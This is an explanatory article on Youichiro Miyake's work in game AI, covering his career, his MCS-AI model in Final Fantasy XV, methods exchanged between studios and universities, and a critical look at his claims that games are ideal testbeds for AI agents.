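# Youichiro Miyake on digital games as a testbed for AI and on the exchange between game AI and academic AI

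## Who is Youichiro Miyake, and how does game AI differ from academic AI?

Youichiro Miyake is a Japanese developer and researcher of artificial intelligence for digital games. He has designed AI for commercial video games since 2004, and he also publishes and teaches as an academic. His subject, digital game AI, is the AI that runs inside a real-time video game or helps people make one. In universities, "game AI" has more often meant programs that play chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess). Miyake tries to get game developers and academic researchers to use each other's methods.

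### Career

Miyake studied mathematics at Kyoto University and earned a master's degree in physics at Osaka University, then entered the doctoral course in engineering at the University of Tokyo. In 2004 he began building game AI at the studio FromSoftware. His games there include *Chromehounds* (2006), in which teams of large armed machines fight over a battlefield, and the fantasy action game *Demon's Souls* (2009). In *Chromehounds*, a "team AI" assigned a strategic goal to each computer-controlled machine, which then broke the goal down, level by level, into smaller ones. The machines moved over a map with labels for sand, water, buildings and bridges. Miyake (三宅) describes the system in his doctoral thesis on how several AIs can cooperate in one game, *デジタルゲームにおける人工知能の動的連携モデルとその実装*. He also wanted to create artificial life, which he described in Rakuten Today's *How AI fulfills gamers'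 'fantasy'* as "something with a body and a mind".

He joined Square Enix, the publisher of the *Final Fantasy* series, in April 2011 as lead AI researcher, and worked on *Final Fantasy XIV* and *Final Fantasy XV*. In January 2022 he became general manager of its AI division, which had 20 members by his own count on the slide-sharing site Speaker Deck. The academic posts came late and close together. According to the Institute of Industrial Science, the University of Tokyo, he became a specially appointed professor at Rikkyo University in April 2020, received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in March 2021 and became a project professor at the institute in October 2022. (Rakuten Today puts the doctorate before 2004, apparently confusing the doctoral course with the degree.)

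In October 2026, GameBusiness.jp introduced Miyake as a professor at Tokyo University of the Arts and a director of DiGRA Japan, the Japanese association for academic research on digital games. The introduction appeared in *ゲームAI開発者・三宅陽一郎と哲学者ユク・ホイが対談！「AIと哲学」テーマのクロストークが11月5日に開催* (2026), which announced his talk with the philosopher Yuk Hui. An undated UTokyo-IIS staff page lists him as a project professor. His standing at Square Enix is less clear. A GameBusiness.jp headline from June 2025 still linked him to the company, but the October 2026 announcement mentions only the games he has worked on there.

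### Two meanings of "game AI"

Miyake opens his teaching slides from July 2026, miyayou's *ゲームと人工知能* (2026), by dividing AI for games into two kinds. (The title means "Games and artificial intelligence", and miyayou is his account name.) The first kind plays a game from outside, taking the place of a human player, and includes the shogi, chess and Go programs that universities study. The second kind, which industry builds, is part of the game itself, and his examples are *Mario*, *Zelda* and *Fortnite*.

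On the academic side, he adds that people in academia can rarely make games, and rarely do. This is a considerable obstacle, because a character's AI is of little use without a body to control, an environment to move in and a player to interact with, so someone has to build the game before the research can start. By contrast, a programmer can implement the rules of Go in an afternoon.

Miyake returned to the point in August 2026 at CEDEC, a Japanese conference for game developers. Kasai (葛西, 2026), in *なぜゲームAI開発の知見は受け継がれにくいのか？* ("Why is knowledge of game AI development so hard to hand down?"), reported him as saying that many university laboratories study Go and shogi, but very few are able to study the AI of digital games. He gave three reasons: even within the industry, few developers and few teachers have ever built such an AI; academics have a history of looking down on digital games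 as a subject; and few games come with source code and a build environment that a researcher can alter.

Miyake's own teaching experience supports this. The graduate school at Rikkyo where he has supervised students opened in 2020, and a few of them each year choose game AI. They spend the first six months of a two-year master's course learning to make a game in Unity or Unreal, two widely used commercial game engines, and only then start on the AI. Tokyo University of the Arts has gone further in teaching students to make games. According to Tokyo University of the Arts' *Department of Games and Interactive Arts*, the university opened the department in April 2026 with 20 places, and its students make games as part of the degree. It is an art school, though, and AI is not its main focus.

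In *From Digital Game AI to Smart City*, Miyake draws a slightly different line, between AI for board games and "real-time interactive AI" in digital games. This does not match the division between AI that plays a game from outside and AI that works inside it. His slides include DeepMind's program that learned Atari games in 2013, its *StarCraft II* player and OpenAI's *Dota 2* team, all of which played digital games in real time but from outside, as a Go program does. AI researchers have therefore worked on video games, but they have mostly left the AI inside the games to the studios.

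The word "AI" also causes trouble, and Miyake devotes a section of the thesis to its different uses in academia and industry. There he uses it to cover both autonomous AI, which senses, decides and acts for itself, and functional AI, which performs a particular function. His slides give several examples of AI that does a single job very well: AlphaGo can only play Go, a cleaning robot can only clean, and a navigation system can only find routes. This was a fair picture of AI when AlphaGo was new, but it does not fit the general-purpose language models of 2026.

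### A Go program and a character in an action game

Go is played on a grid, the players take turns, and both see every stone. A program can therefore treat each position as a fixed problem and spend a long time searching for the best move. Miyake's slides show the basic method. From the current position, the program plays out each candidate move to the end of the game several times, choosing the later moves more or less at random, and counts the wins. If three candidates win two, four and three games out of five, the second looks best, and the program then gives more of its trial games to the promising branches. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals, likewise aims only to maximize its chance of winning, but it adds neural networks to the search. One estimates how likely an expert is to play each move, and another predicts who will win from a given position.

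A non-player character (NPC) is a game character that the computer controls. In an action game, an NPC acts in continuous time and space, and the player keeps moving while it decides what to do. Miyake puts the time for a decision at close to a sixtieth of a second, the length of one frame in a game that redraws the screen sixty times a second. An action game goes through 3,600 frames in the time a Go program might spend on a one-minute move. However, the NPC's move does not have to be the best one. Miyake describes board games as easy for an AI to think about, but still hard.

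Game AI also differs in that the limits on what an NPC can see are artificial. The game's software holds the exact position of everything in its world, and developers could pass all of it to every enemy, but then nobody could surprise an enemy or hide from it. Developers therefore commonly give characters limited senses. In *Final Fantasy XV*, a character has a fan-shaped sensor and does not perceive anything outside the fan.

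Game AI and academic AI differ most deeply in what counts as success. In a game that people buy for pleasure, an opponent that always wins is a failure. Masanobu Endo, who designed the 1983 shooting game *Xevious*, explained on television in 1987 that the game contained a very simple AI that estimated the player's skill and sent stronger or weaker enemies accordingly. This let less skilled players keep going for longer while still giving skilled players some drama near the end.

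The same preference appears in a master's project that Kuwahara, a Rikkyo student, presented alongside Miyake at CEDEC. Kuwahara taught a dragon to fly using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward depended on the load factor, the force a roller coaster rider feels, which is 1G on a straight and higher in a sharp bend. By changing the target load in one reward function, Kuwahara got both level flight and violent turns, where the usual approach would need a separate reward for each. He also compared a classical control method with a learned controller at balancing a pen on its end. The classical method got better numerical results, while the learned controller wobbled much as a person would. According to Kasai, Kuwahara argued that this is what matters in a game.

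A university laboratory might prefer Go because it can report a win rate in a paper, whereas people have to watch a dragon fly to judge whether it looks convincing.

### Character AI, meta AI and spatial AI

Miyake distinguishes three AIs inside a game. Character AI is the brain of one NPC. It perceives the surroundings, interprets them, decides what to do and turns the decision into movement. Meta AI monitors the whole game and changes its course, for example by placing enemies or giving characters orders. Spatial AI analyses terrain and situations and passes the results to the other two in a simplified form that they can use. In one of the slides, soil has a pathfinding weight of 0.5 and swamp 0.8, so a character looking for a route has a reason to avoid the swamp. Miyake's earlier texts describe a narrower "navigation AI", which guided characters when they requested a route and had no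 link to the meta AI. Spatial AI can also send the meta AI information without a request, and it sometimes controls a character directly.

Of the three, meta AI is probably the least familiar to people who think of game AI as a clever opponent. Miyake's main example is the "AI Director" of *Left 4 Dead* (2008), a game by the American company Valve in which a small group of players fights through hordes of zombies. The Director, which is separate from the AI of the individual zombies, estimates how tense the players are. It sends in enemies until the tension passes a target, holds the peak for three to five seconds, then cuts the number of enemies to a minimum for 30 to 45 seconds while the players head for a safe area. New enemies appear only in rooms that the players cannot see, either ahead of them or behind.

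In *Final Fantasy XV* (2016), a companion standing on the far side of a car from the player runs round it to talk face to face. Miyake's thesis gives this as an example of the three AIs working together. Going by the roles he gives them, the meta AI would pick the moment for the talk, the spatial AI would find a place to stand and a way round the car, and the character AI would do the running, turning and talking. All this is necessary because the player can be standing anywhere. Miyake calls this arrangement the MCS-AI Dynamic Cooperative Model, after the initials of meta, character and spatial. In it, the three AIs run independently and exchange messages and data.

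### From scripts to agents

Early game characters followed simple rules. In *Pac-Man* (1980), the red monster heads for the square Pac-Man is on, and the pink one heads for a square three ahead of his mouth. The cyan one aims for the point opposite the red monster, with Pac-Man in the middle. The orange one behaves like the red until it comes within about 130 dots of Pac-Man, and then wanders at random. All four follow a timetable. In one version, they keep to their corners for seven seconds, attack for twenty, rest for another seven and attack again. In a small maze of fixed squares, these rules were enough to make the monsters feel like distinct characters. Miyake retrospectively counts the timetable as an early piece of meta AI.

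Larger games relied on scripts, in which a developer writes out what a character will do at a given place and moment. Scripts work well when the developer can foresee the situation. On Miyake's timeline, games began to move into three dimensions around 1994, and their worlds kept growing. Developers had to script scene after scene, and a player who strayed from the expected path could leave a character with nothing sensible to do. Miyake dates the change to 1999, when scripted characters had reached their limits in large games and developers brought in techniques for autonomous agents from academic research. These agents sense their surroundings, decide for themselves and act.

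In the thesis, Miyake credits story-led games, such as role-playing games, with developing meta AI, and action games with developing character AI and spatial AI. Will Wright, the designer of *The Sims*, defined the term "meta AI" in 2005, three years before the AI Director. Open-world games, which let the player roam freely over a large area, rose from about 2010 and needed all three kinds of AI at once. Miyake took part in the history he describes, and his timeline ends with his own model. However, he places the turning point five years before he entered the industry and credits academics with it.

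According to Miyake, the basic design of the characters he builds comes from university research, and he thinks universities can benefit in return. He argues that a digital game is the most suitable virtual setting for studying and evaluating AI, because a character in it must perceive, decide and act as one whole agent. He concludes that developers and academics should adopt each other's methods.

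## Why does he regard digital games as a laboratory for autonomous agents?

Miyake's argument dates back at least to 2015, and it is short enough to set out in three steps:

1. The worlds of digital games are larger, more complex and more detailed than any other virtual world.
2. A character has to live in such a world. It must recognize its surroundings, decide what to do and fit its movements to the place it is in. Making a character therefore means making one whole intelligence, whereas academic research mostly makes single functions.
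3. So digital games are the most suitable virtual setting for studying and evaluating AI.

Miyake's conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that researchers learn more from a setting that requires a whole intelligence than from one that requires a single function. This is plausible if they want to know how perception, memory and action fit together, but much less plausible if they want to improve speech recognition, for which a large set of recordings would be more useful. The argument therefore works best when applied to agents rather than to AI in general.

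In his thesis, Miyake makes the more modest claim that games also offer an experimental ground (実験場) for AI because the industry's engineers and artists are good at building vast, complicated spaces together.

### The loop between a character and its world

In Miyake's view, a character is whole because of its agent architecture, a design that game developers adopted from robotics. It has six parts. Sensors take in information from the game world, and a recognition module combines it into a single picture of the situation. Memory keeps what the character has learned. A decision module chooses what to do, an action module turns the choice into a movement, and effectors carry it out. The effector is usually the character's body, but in a game it can also be a weapon or a spell. The movement changes the game world, and the loop repeats when the sensors detect the change.

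Miyake calls what moves around this loop the information flow. Incoming data activates each module in turn, so the character doesn't need a script to trigger its thinking. A second flow circulates among the character's memories and thoughts. In a lecture abstract for Kyushu University, Miyake argues that a character differs from ordinary information processing because it accumulates memories and changes its own structure by learning. He adds that it also seeks out the information it needs to act.

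A character makes decisions on several levels at once, and a higher level can overrule a lower one. Miyake's thesis illustrates this with a sword fight. The lowest level is a reflex to dodge when a sword comes down. The level above can hold back the dodge if the sword is slow enough for the character to block with a shield and counterattack. On the third level, the character considers running away, and on the top level it weighs up the whole stage, including whether to help a companion. Each level has its own sensors and runs independently.

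All this has to happen within a thirtieth or a sixtieth of a second. Games update faster than film's 24 frames a second because they must seem to respond at once. At 30 frames a second, a character moving at three metres a second covers ten centimetres per frame, and in principle it can make a new decision every frame. Some commercial characters decide less often. In *Blade & Soul*, by the Korean company NCSOFT, a neural network chose a move every 100 milliseconds based on the state of the fight.

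### An apple and a door

Suppose a hungry guard in a game walks down a corridor with an apple on the floor and a closed door at the far end. A player recognizes the apple, but to the game's software it is only a collection of polygons, so developers attach a description to it in advance. In Miyake's 2012 paper on research topics for game AI, the apple's description is "apple, can be eaten, red", and a door is marked as able to open. "Can be eaten" and "can open" are affordances, a term from ecological psychology for what a thing lets an agent do.

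The guard's sensors detect an apple and a door. The recognition module reads their labels and positions, which are food two metres ahead and an exit beyond it. The guard's memory records that the player ran out through the door a moment ago. The decision module gets a list of possible actions from the labels and has to choose between eating the apple and chasing the player. If it chooses to eat because the guard is hungry, the action module works out where the hand has to go, and the guard bends down and eats. On the next pass through the loop, the sensors detect only the door.

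In Miyake's teaching slides, a lever has an action, "push down", and an effect, "door opens". If the door doesn't open by hand, a guard that wants to get through must first walk to the lever. Another object's labels give a direction in which a character can push it, a hardness of 0.9 and a weight of 0.4, and show that a character can't lift it or stand on it.

Labels also save a lot of work. A game may contain dozens of different chairs, and no studio can animate a character sitting down on each one. If every chair is labelled with its height and the direction it faces, the software can adjust one animation to fit them all. In *BioShock Infinite* (2013), labels on sofas mark where a character can sit, and labels on high windows mark a point to look up at.

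The obvious objection is that the labels remove much of the hard problem of perception, because someone has already worked out what the apple is and what it is for, and entered that information. Miyake compared his characters to self-driving cars in his interview with Rakuten Today because both must recognize changing surroundings and act in real time, but a car gets no label for a child who runs into the road. He accepts a version of this objection in the thesis, where he writes that if games move out into real space, a character's recognition will have to become probabilistic, whereas inside a game it is certain.

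The best reply is that researchers can leave the labels out, as Google DeepMind did with the agent in *SIMA 2* (2025). The agent receives only the screen image from the game and acts through 96 keyboard keys and a mouse. DeepMind trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Goat Simulator 3*, mostly on recordings of people playing. It then tested the agent in games it had not been trained on, including *ASKA*, a Viking survival game which went on sale in June 2024, and *Minecraft*, with 50 tasks in 15 configurations each. DeepMind reports that the agent came much closer to human performance than its predecessor and coped well with unfamiliar games.

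Games can therefore test perception, but this example weakens Miyake's argument because DeepMind's agent is not a character in his sense. It plays from outside, like a human player, and the game's own software still moves the legs and hands of the figure it controls. The labelled world remains useful because it lets a researcher study decisions and cooperation without solving vision first.

### Testing models of consciousness

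In February 2017 Miyake took the laboratory idea further in a talk to a "consciousness club" in Tokyo run by Ryota Kanai, the head of the company Araya. He wrote in the abstract, reproduced in Synced's *Awareness and Consciousness of Game Character in Digital Game World*, that a digital game is "a good field to test consciousness models". He reasoned that a character has to perceive its own body and mind as well as its environment. His 2012 paper had already described the purpose of such models as turning an agent from an efficient processor of information into an intelligence with self-awareness and attention. He also told Rakuten Today that he would eventually like to make characters self-conscious and able to understand players just by watching how they play.

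The proposal lacks an account of which results would count for or against a model. The 2012 paper gives one example, an architecture called CERA-CRANIUM, and notes that it won the 2K BotPrize. In that contest, programs and people play a shooting game together, and the program hardest to tell from a person wins. The victory is evidence that CERA-CRANIUM moved and fought like a human being, but it is very weak evidence about consciousness, because a program with no such model could learn to do the same.

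The difficulty is general, because games reward believability. In the same paper, Miyake writes that players may not believe in a character's emotional mechanism, however elaborate it is, so developers should distinguish the player's impression from the mechanism. In the thesis, he writes that the purpose of AI in an action game is to entertain people and make the game work, and that the AI is not an end in itself. A studio therefore has little reason to develop a character's AI further once the character is convincing. The reporter from Synced, an AI researcher, was surprised by how simple the rules in *Final Fantasy XV* were and how little learning they involved.

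Miyake could answer that researchers need not measure what studios reward. They can inspect every value in a game character's memory. They could also remove the supposed consciousness module, rerun the same scene and see whether the behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Nobody can do this experiment as cleanly on a brain. It would show whether the module affects the character's behaviour, but not that the character feels anything. Miyake's abstract mentions that developers and researchers had tried many models, but Synced's account of the talk is mostly about the AI of *Final Fantasy XV* and reports no results from those models.

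### Are games the most suitable setting?

Miyake calls digital games "most suitable" but offers no measurements to support the comparison. He limits the claim to virtual settings, which excludes physical robots but leaves robot simulators as a rival to games. His slides include one, Nvidia's driving simulator, as an example of training in simulation for use in reality. A company building a car needs accurate simulation of cameras and traffic more than a beautiful fantasy world.

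The best support for Miyake comes from researchers who could choose between games and other simulators. According to *SIMA 2*, physics simulators have driven much progress in robotics, but their complexity is limited by the physical realism and objects their builders can include, which led other researchers to use commercial games. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes another agent that plays many games, calls video games an "ideal platform" for training and evaluation. However, both teams build game agents, so they are hardly neutral. A proper test would train the same agent in games and in rival simulators, then compare what it could do.

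*Lumine* (2025) is evidence that games are useful for developing autonomous agents. It describes an agent that a ByteDance team trained in the open-world game *Genshin Impact*. The agent finished a five-hour storyline in real time, about as efficiently as a person, and could also play other games without further training. It receives an image of the screen five times a second and acts thirty times a second. This matches the pace Miyake asks of a character, but the agent processes only one frame in six and reasons only when necessary.

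These projects also suggest that the variety of game worlds may matter more than their size and detail, which Miyake emphasizes in his first premise. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model trained on 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games. In games new to it, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game agents, cites similar evidence from outside games that agents trained on a wider range of web tasks did better on unfamiliar ones. DeepMind also tried its agent in new interactive worlds generated from written descriptions by the model Genie 3, a kind of competitor that game studios did not have in 2015.

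ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small, abstract puzzle games rather than detailed worlds. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that, at launch, people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

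In March, very plain games exposed a large weakness in models that were already strong elsewhere, and by November the best model had largely overcome it. This supports using games to test agents and suggests that the games need not be large and detailed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher in a setup adapted to it, which fits Miyake's emphasis on architecture. But ARC-AGI-3 leaves out most of what he means by a character, because its games advance only when the player moves and there is no body to coordinate.

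### Autonomy and the problem frame

On 20 May 2026 Miyake spoke to a study group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications about the future relationship between people and digital technology. He divided intelligence into three elements. Autonomy (自律性) means being aware of oneself in the world and designing one's own learning to suit the environment. Agency (主体性) means entering deeply into the world and becoming the starting point of one's own actions. Intellectual ability covers functions such as reasoning, learning and decision-making. He told the group that fully autonomous AI does not exist yet but will advance rapidly in the 2030s.

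This is hard to reconcile with his earlier writing. The thesis defines autonomous AI so broadly that chess and Go programs qualify, as do the characters of *Final Fantasy XV*. In the 2026 talk he still describes autonomous AI as sensing, judging and acting for itself, but now treats it as equivalent to general AI. He uses "agents" for systems that do the same for a single function, and says they date from the 1990s.

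The simplest explanation is that Miyake has raised the standard for autonomy. His characters were autonomous in that nobody steered them from moment to moment. They did not design their own learning, so by the 2026 definition they are only agents, not autonomous ones. This is a problem for the 2015 argument, in which a character was valuable because it was more than a single function. The argument still holds if "whole" refers to the loop of sensing, remembering, deciding and moving, which a guard in a game carries out even if guarding is all it can do. On this reading, games are a laboratory for complete agents, and only potentially for autonomous ones.

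Miyake also told the study group that people can create and change the frame of a problem, while most AI cannot leave the frame it is given. On the next slide he drops the "most" and says that AI never creates its own problems, can only solve those that people set, and cannot solve even similar ones. The last claim is wrong, since *NitroGen*, *Lumine* and DeepMind's agent handled games they had not trained on, and GPT-6.2 Astra had to work out the rules and goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games for itself.

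The claim that AI never creates its own problems is harder to judge. In *SIMA 2*, DeepMind describes an experiment in which one Gemini model invents tasks in a new world, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. The agent learned new skills this way without people setting each task, so in the ordinary sense of the words, an AI system created its own problems. Miyake could reply that people still built the system and decided what it was for. That is true, but if that is enough to rule out the example, no AI that people build could count as a counterexample, and we could no longer learn anything about what AI can do from the claim.

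The game designer Frank Lantz offers a more useful version of the claim. In a 2024 essay, he argues that Go programs are stuck inside the game. Amateurs can beat some of the strongest with a simple trick, and the program keeps losing because it has no concept of losing. Only the programmers notice, care and decide to change something. Lantz considers this part of playing a game, along with the freedom to get bored and stop. By this standard, an agent leaves its frame when it recognizes that the task itself is wrong or pointless and takes up another. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for this, because its designers have fixed the goal of every game. An agent has to discover that goal and gets no credit for preferring a different one.

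## Which methods have passed between universities and game studios, and with what results?

Most of the methods in Miyake's account went from universities to studios, and the studios usually changed them to suit players.

### What games took from research

The agent architecture of modern game characters draws heavily on C4, a design for the minds of virtual creatures that the Synthetic Characters Group at the MIT Media Lab presented at the Game Developers Conference in 2001. According to Miyake's thesis, the shooter *Halo* used the design for its characters the same year, and *F.E.A.R.* (2005) and *Killzone 2* (2009) followed. In a 2012 paper, he traces the agent designs of all modern first-person shooters to C4. Few studios release their code, so it is hard to check whether this is true of all of them, but *Halo* has a direct connection through Damian Isla, who co-wrote the C4 paper and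 became lead AI programmer on *Halo 2* and *Halo 3*.

C4 adapts the blackboard, which researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s to make small specialized programs work together. The programs communicate only by writing results to a shared memory, the blackboard, and reading them there, while an arbiter controls whose turn it is. In C4, the programs are the modules of one character's mind and the blackboard is its memory. There is no arbiter because the modules always run in the same order. A guard's perception module might write that the player is behind a door, and the decision module can use this without information about how the guard found out. A studio can therefore replace one module and keep the rest, which helps when designers keep changing their requirements.

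*F.E.A.R.*, a shooter by Monolith Productions, brought real-time planning into games. Its developers gave each action a list of preconditions and effects, a format that goes back to STRIPS, a planner developed at the Stanford Research Institute in the early 1970s. Suppose a soldier's goal is to shoot the player, but his gun is empty. Shooting requires a loaded gun, and reloading produces one, so the planner puts reloading before shooting. If the situation changes, the planner makes a new plan from the same actions, so developers don't have to write out every sequence in advance. Miyake reported in 2012 that the industry regarded this planner as the most innovative work of the past decade, and he called planning the most promising way for future characters to make decisions.

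Miyake's next big game, *Final Fantasy XV*, mostly did without planning. Its characters use simpler structures, described below, to choose what to do, although its crowds still use the STRIPS format of preconditions and effects. The precondition for a townsperson to sit down is a nearby chair that nobody has reserved. The effects are that the chair becomes reserved, the person is sitting, and a timer starts for getting up 10 to 15 minutes later. The software checks such rules one by one and applies one whose preconditions hold, which may make other rules applicable. It does not search ahead to build a plan.

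*Astronoka* shows how much a studio may need to adapt an academic method. In this game by muumuu (dated 1998 in Miyake's 2012 paper and 1997 in his thesis), the player grows vegetables and sets traps for the pests that eat them. The pests evolve through a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. Each pest has 56 numbers as genes, for traits such as leg strength and resistance to particular traps. The further a pest gets through the traps, the more likely it is to have offspring, which combine genes from two parents with a mutation rate of 3%.

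Evolution at this pace would be too slow for a player to notice. The player sees one pest try the traps once, but the game simulates 20 pests over five generations in the background. It runs more generations when the pests are improving slowly and fewer when they are improving quickly, so that the player sees steady progress. The developers controlled the algorithm's speed because pests that suddenly became unstoppable would ruin the game, whereas a researcher would normally want it to find good solutions as fast as possible.

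Even research on Go has been useful to studios. Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out candidate moves many times, came from computer Go in 2006. The strategy game *Total War: Rome II* (2013) used it to divide limited resources among tasks and to choose sequences of actions, while another method chose the tasks. Once a program could play the whole game, the developers could also run many games at high speed to check the balance. AI that plays a game and AI that is part of one are therefore not strictly separate.

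### Why did studios avoid learning?

In 2012 Miyake saw a large difference between academic AI and game AI in that studios hardly ever used learning algorithms. He said this was because developers found the principles hard to understand, could not easily control whether and when training would converge on a stable result, and had trouble adjusting what a program had learned to fit a game's design. He expected learning to bring a breakthrough in the next generation of games.

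Some games used learning even then. In *Creatures* (1996), players taught small animals words and actions by stroking or slapping them, which changed a neural network of several thousand nodes. *Forza Motorsport* (2005) divided each track into segments and learned how far a player strayed from the ideal line in each, so that a computer-controlled car could imitate that player's driving. But by the thesis's count, only a few games a year from 1995 to 2020 included learning or evolution.

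By 2020, machine learning had spread mainly to work that supports a game, such as testing and cheat detection. The studio DeNA trained programs to play its card-and-board game *Gyakuten Othellonia* against themselves to check whether a new character was too strong before releasing it. In *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, deep learning was used to pick out suspected cheaters for people to review. A developer can ignore a mistake made by one of these programs, but players see the mistakes of a badly trained enemy.

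The developers of the fighting game *Blade & Soul* had made progress on getting a neural network to fit a design. They wanted aggressive, balanced and defensive fighters, so they added rewards and penalties based on a fighter's distance from its opponent and the ratio of their health. A designer could thus influence a fighter's style through the reward, much as Kuwahara later did with his dragon. But when something went wrong, developers usually still had to retrain the network from the beginning.

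The best-known case since then is Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI trained by reinforcement learning to race in *Gran Turismo Sport*. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman et al., *Nature*, 2022) reports the results. In July 2021 a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best human players by 86 points to 70, although Sophy was faster when driving alone. The researchers then changed the training, including the rewards and the practice opponents, and Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. The reward favoured progress along the track but penalized collisions, because ramming other cars may be fast but is not acceptable racing. A version of Sophy appeared in *Gran Turismo 7* in 2023.

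Sophy shows that training a driver by machine learning can converge, and that the resulting driver can follow a sport's etiquette and reach paying customers. It does less to remove Miyake's first obstacle, because a specialist laboratory trained it. Racing also suits learning unusually well, since lap times and finishing positions measure most of what the designers want, while a companion in a role-playing game has no comparable measure.

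Miyake wrote in his thesis that, as of March 2020, implementations of his own model relied mostly on hand-built rules and structures, because learned components gave unpredictable results and could make the whole system unstable. He left combining hand-built and learned components for future work.

### What Miyake offered in return

Miyake's main contribution in the other direction is MCS-AI, his general model of game AI. A 2020 paper in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) describes an earlier version, which still had navigation AI. Both the paper and the thesis use *Final Fantasy XV* as the example. According to the thesis, the team based the game on the MCS-AI model from early in its design, but at least the name "spatial AI" seems to have come later.

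Miyake's model addresses a weakness of games that combined scripts with autonomous characters. To make a character walk somewhere and deliver a line, the script switched off the character's own AI, so the character could not respond to anything unexpected. In Miyake's model, the meta AI gives the character a goal, and the character's AI keeps running and works out how to achieve it.

In Miyake's example, the meta AI needs one enemy to attack the player from behind. It finds the enemies within 20 metres of the player and queries the spatial AI about each one's route. The spatial AI returns whether each enemy can reach the player and at what path cost, and the meta AI sends the order to the enemy with the lowest path cost. That enemy's character AI turns "attack from behind" into two actions, getting within sword range and swinging the sword, which the animation system carries out. The character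 AI then reports the result to the meta AI. The other enemies receive no order and continue to choose their own actions.

Requests can also start with a character. When the player is close to defeat in *Final Fantasy XV*, all three companions may be ready to help, but it looks foolish if they all abandon the fight at once. Each character AI therefore requests permission from the meta AI. The meta AI approves one, based on distance and who is busy fighting, and has the others say something like "I'll leave it to you" while they fight on. This small case is a good argument for a meta AI, since each companion's decision to help is sensible on its own and the problem arises only when all three act together.

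### What the model did in Final Fantasy XV

The meta AI in *Final Fantasy XV* directs characters through nine "AI modes", such as leading the player, following, waiting and going to a place. Every character has the same modes, but developers can implement them differently for each one, so one character scratches its head while waiting and another looks around. According to the thesis abstract, the team set these modes at 5,978 places in the game.

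The total is less impressive when broken down, because about 60% of the uses are basic stage directions, with 1,987 for waiting or turning and 1,582 for going somewhere. Another 1,187 only return a character to its normal behaviour. Leading and following the player, which sound most like companionship, account for 14 and 22 uses respectively. Miyake attributes these low counts to the team's use of templates, which let a few settings cover many scenes.

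The meta AI and character AI also sent the spatial AI 135 types of query. A typical query generates candidate points on the navigation mesh, a map of the ground where characters can walk, then removes unsuitable points and scores the rest. For example, developers can exclude points within a 30-degree angle in front of the player, require a distance of at least ten metres and prefer the nearest point that remains. If the game repeats this query as the player turns, a monster will keep circling to stay out of sight. Developers don't have to mark hiding places on the map, and the same query works in a forest or a town.

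Characters make decisions using "AI Graphs", which designers can draw with a mouse. An AI Graph combines two common structures: state machines, which list situations such as fighting or resting and the conditions for moving between them, and behaviour trees, which arrange actions into sequences and alternatives. A state can contain a behaviour tree, which can contain another state machine, and so on. The graphs for monsters and soldiers have three layers, and those for the companions have 15. A monster fights for a few seconds or minutes, while a companion travels with the player for dozens of hours and has to cope with towns, car journeys and battles.

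The companions, however, used only state machines, so the most complicated characters in the game did not use the combination that made AI Graph new. The team also had to put some choices into tables, because drawing them as graphs would have taken too many nodes.

These figures show that the developers used the model throughout a very large commercial game, which is an achievement for a general theory. They do not show that the model made the game better, because nobody built a version of *Final Fantasy XV* with the older architecture for comparison, and a count of modes or layers measures how much the team built rather than how believable the characters are.

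### How much work did it save?

Miyake estimates that producing a game's content with the model is tens to hundreds of times more efficient than scripting every scene, not counting the initial effort of building the framework and tools. His highest figure is for an imaginary large game. He multiplies the number of characters by the number of AI modules each has and the number of times each module runs, subtracts repetitions, and gets the equivalent of 6.09 million scripts. He estimates the work for the AI system at 33,000 in the same units, about 180 times less. For a medium-sized game, the AI system takes about a quarter of the work of scripting, and for a small game, scripting takes less work.

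The result depends heavily on the assumption that each module of the five main characters runs 100,000 times and that each run differs enough to need its own script. With 10,000 runs, the advantage falls from about 180 times to about 50. In practice, no studio would write six million scripts. It would reuse scripts or design a simpler game, so the calculation is better evidence that scripting cannot produce such a game than that the model saves a particular amount of money.

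Miyake's estimated savings are lower for *Final Fantasy XV* itself. One calculation combines nine modes with 135 queries to get 1,215 possible behaviours, and assigns 30 units of effort to a script, 80 to a mode and 10 to a query. Scripts would then take 36,450 units and the model 2,070, so scripts would take about 18 times as much effort. This assumes that every combination is worth having. His other calculation is more realistic because it uses the 5,978 places where the team actually set a mode, and it gives a ratio of about six. The effort values in both are still his assumptions rather than records of hours worked, and both still leave out the work of building the tools.

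### The Pac-Man experiment

Miyake also tested whether the MCS-AI model changes how people think about game design. In 2020 he recruited 26 people with game development experience and asked them for new ideas for *Pac-Man*. All of them spent five minutes reading a description of the older model, with navigation AI, and 20 minutes writing ideas. Then 13 reread that description while the other 13 read about the MCS-AI model, and everyone wrote for another 20 minutes.

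After reading about the MCS-AI model, people produced an average of 0.53 ideas each that mentioned all three AIs, compared with 0.10 after reading about the older model. In one of these ideas, the spatial AI calculates several routes for Pac-Man and the monsters, and the meta AI directs the monsters to leave Pac-Man fewer ways out. Ideas linking only two AIs became less common, and the total number of ideas did not increase.

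The fivefold difference results partly from how Miyake made the comparison. The figure for the older model includes everyone's first attempt, when hardly anyone linked all three AIs. In the second round alone, the MCS-AI group produced seven ideas that linked all three, and the comparison group produced three. Miyake's table of answers shows that four of the 13 people in the MCS-AI group wrote those seven ideas, including one person who wrote three, while three of the 13 people in the comparison group wrote one each. The number of people who linked all three AIs was therefore almost the same in both groups.

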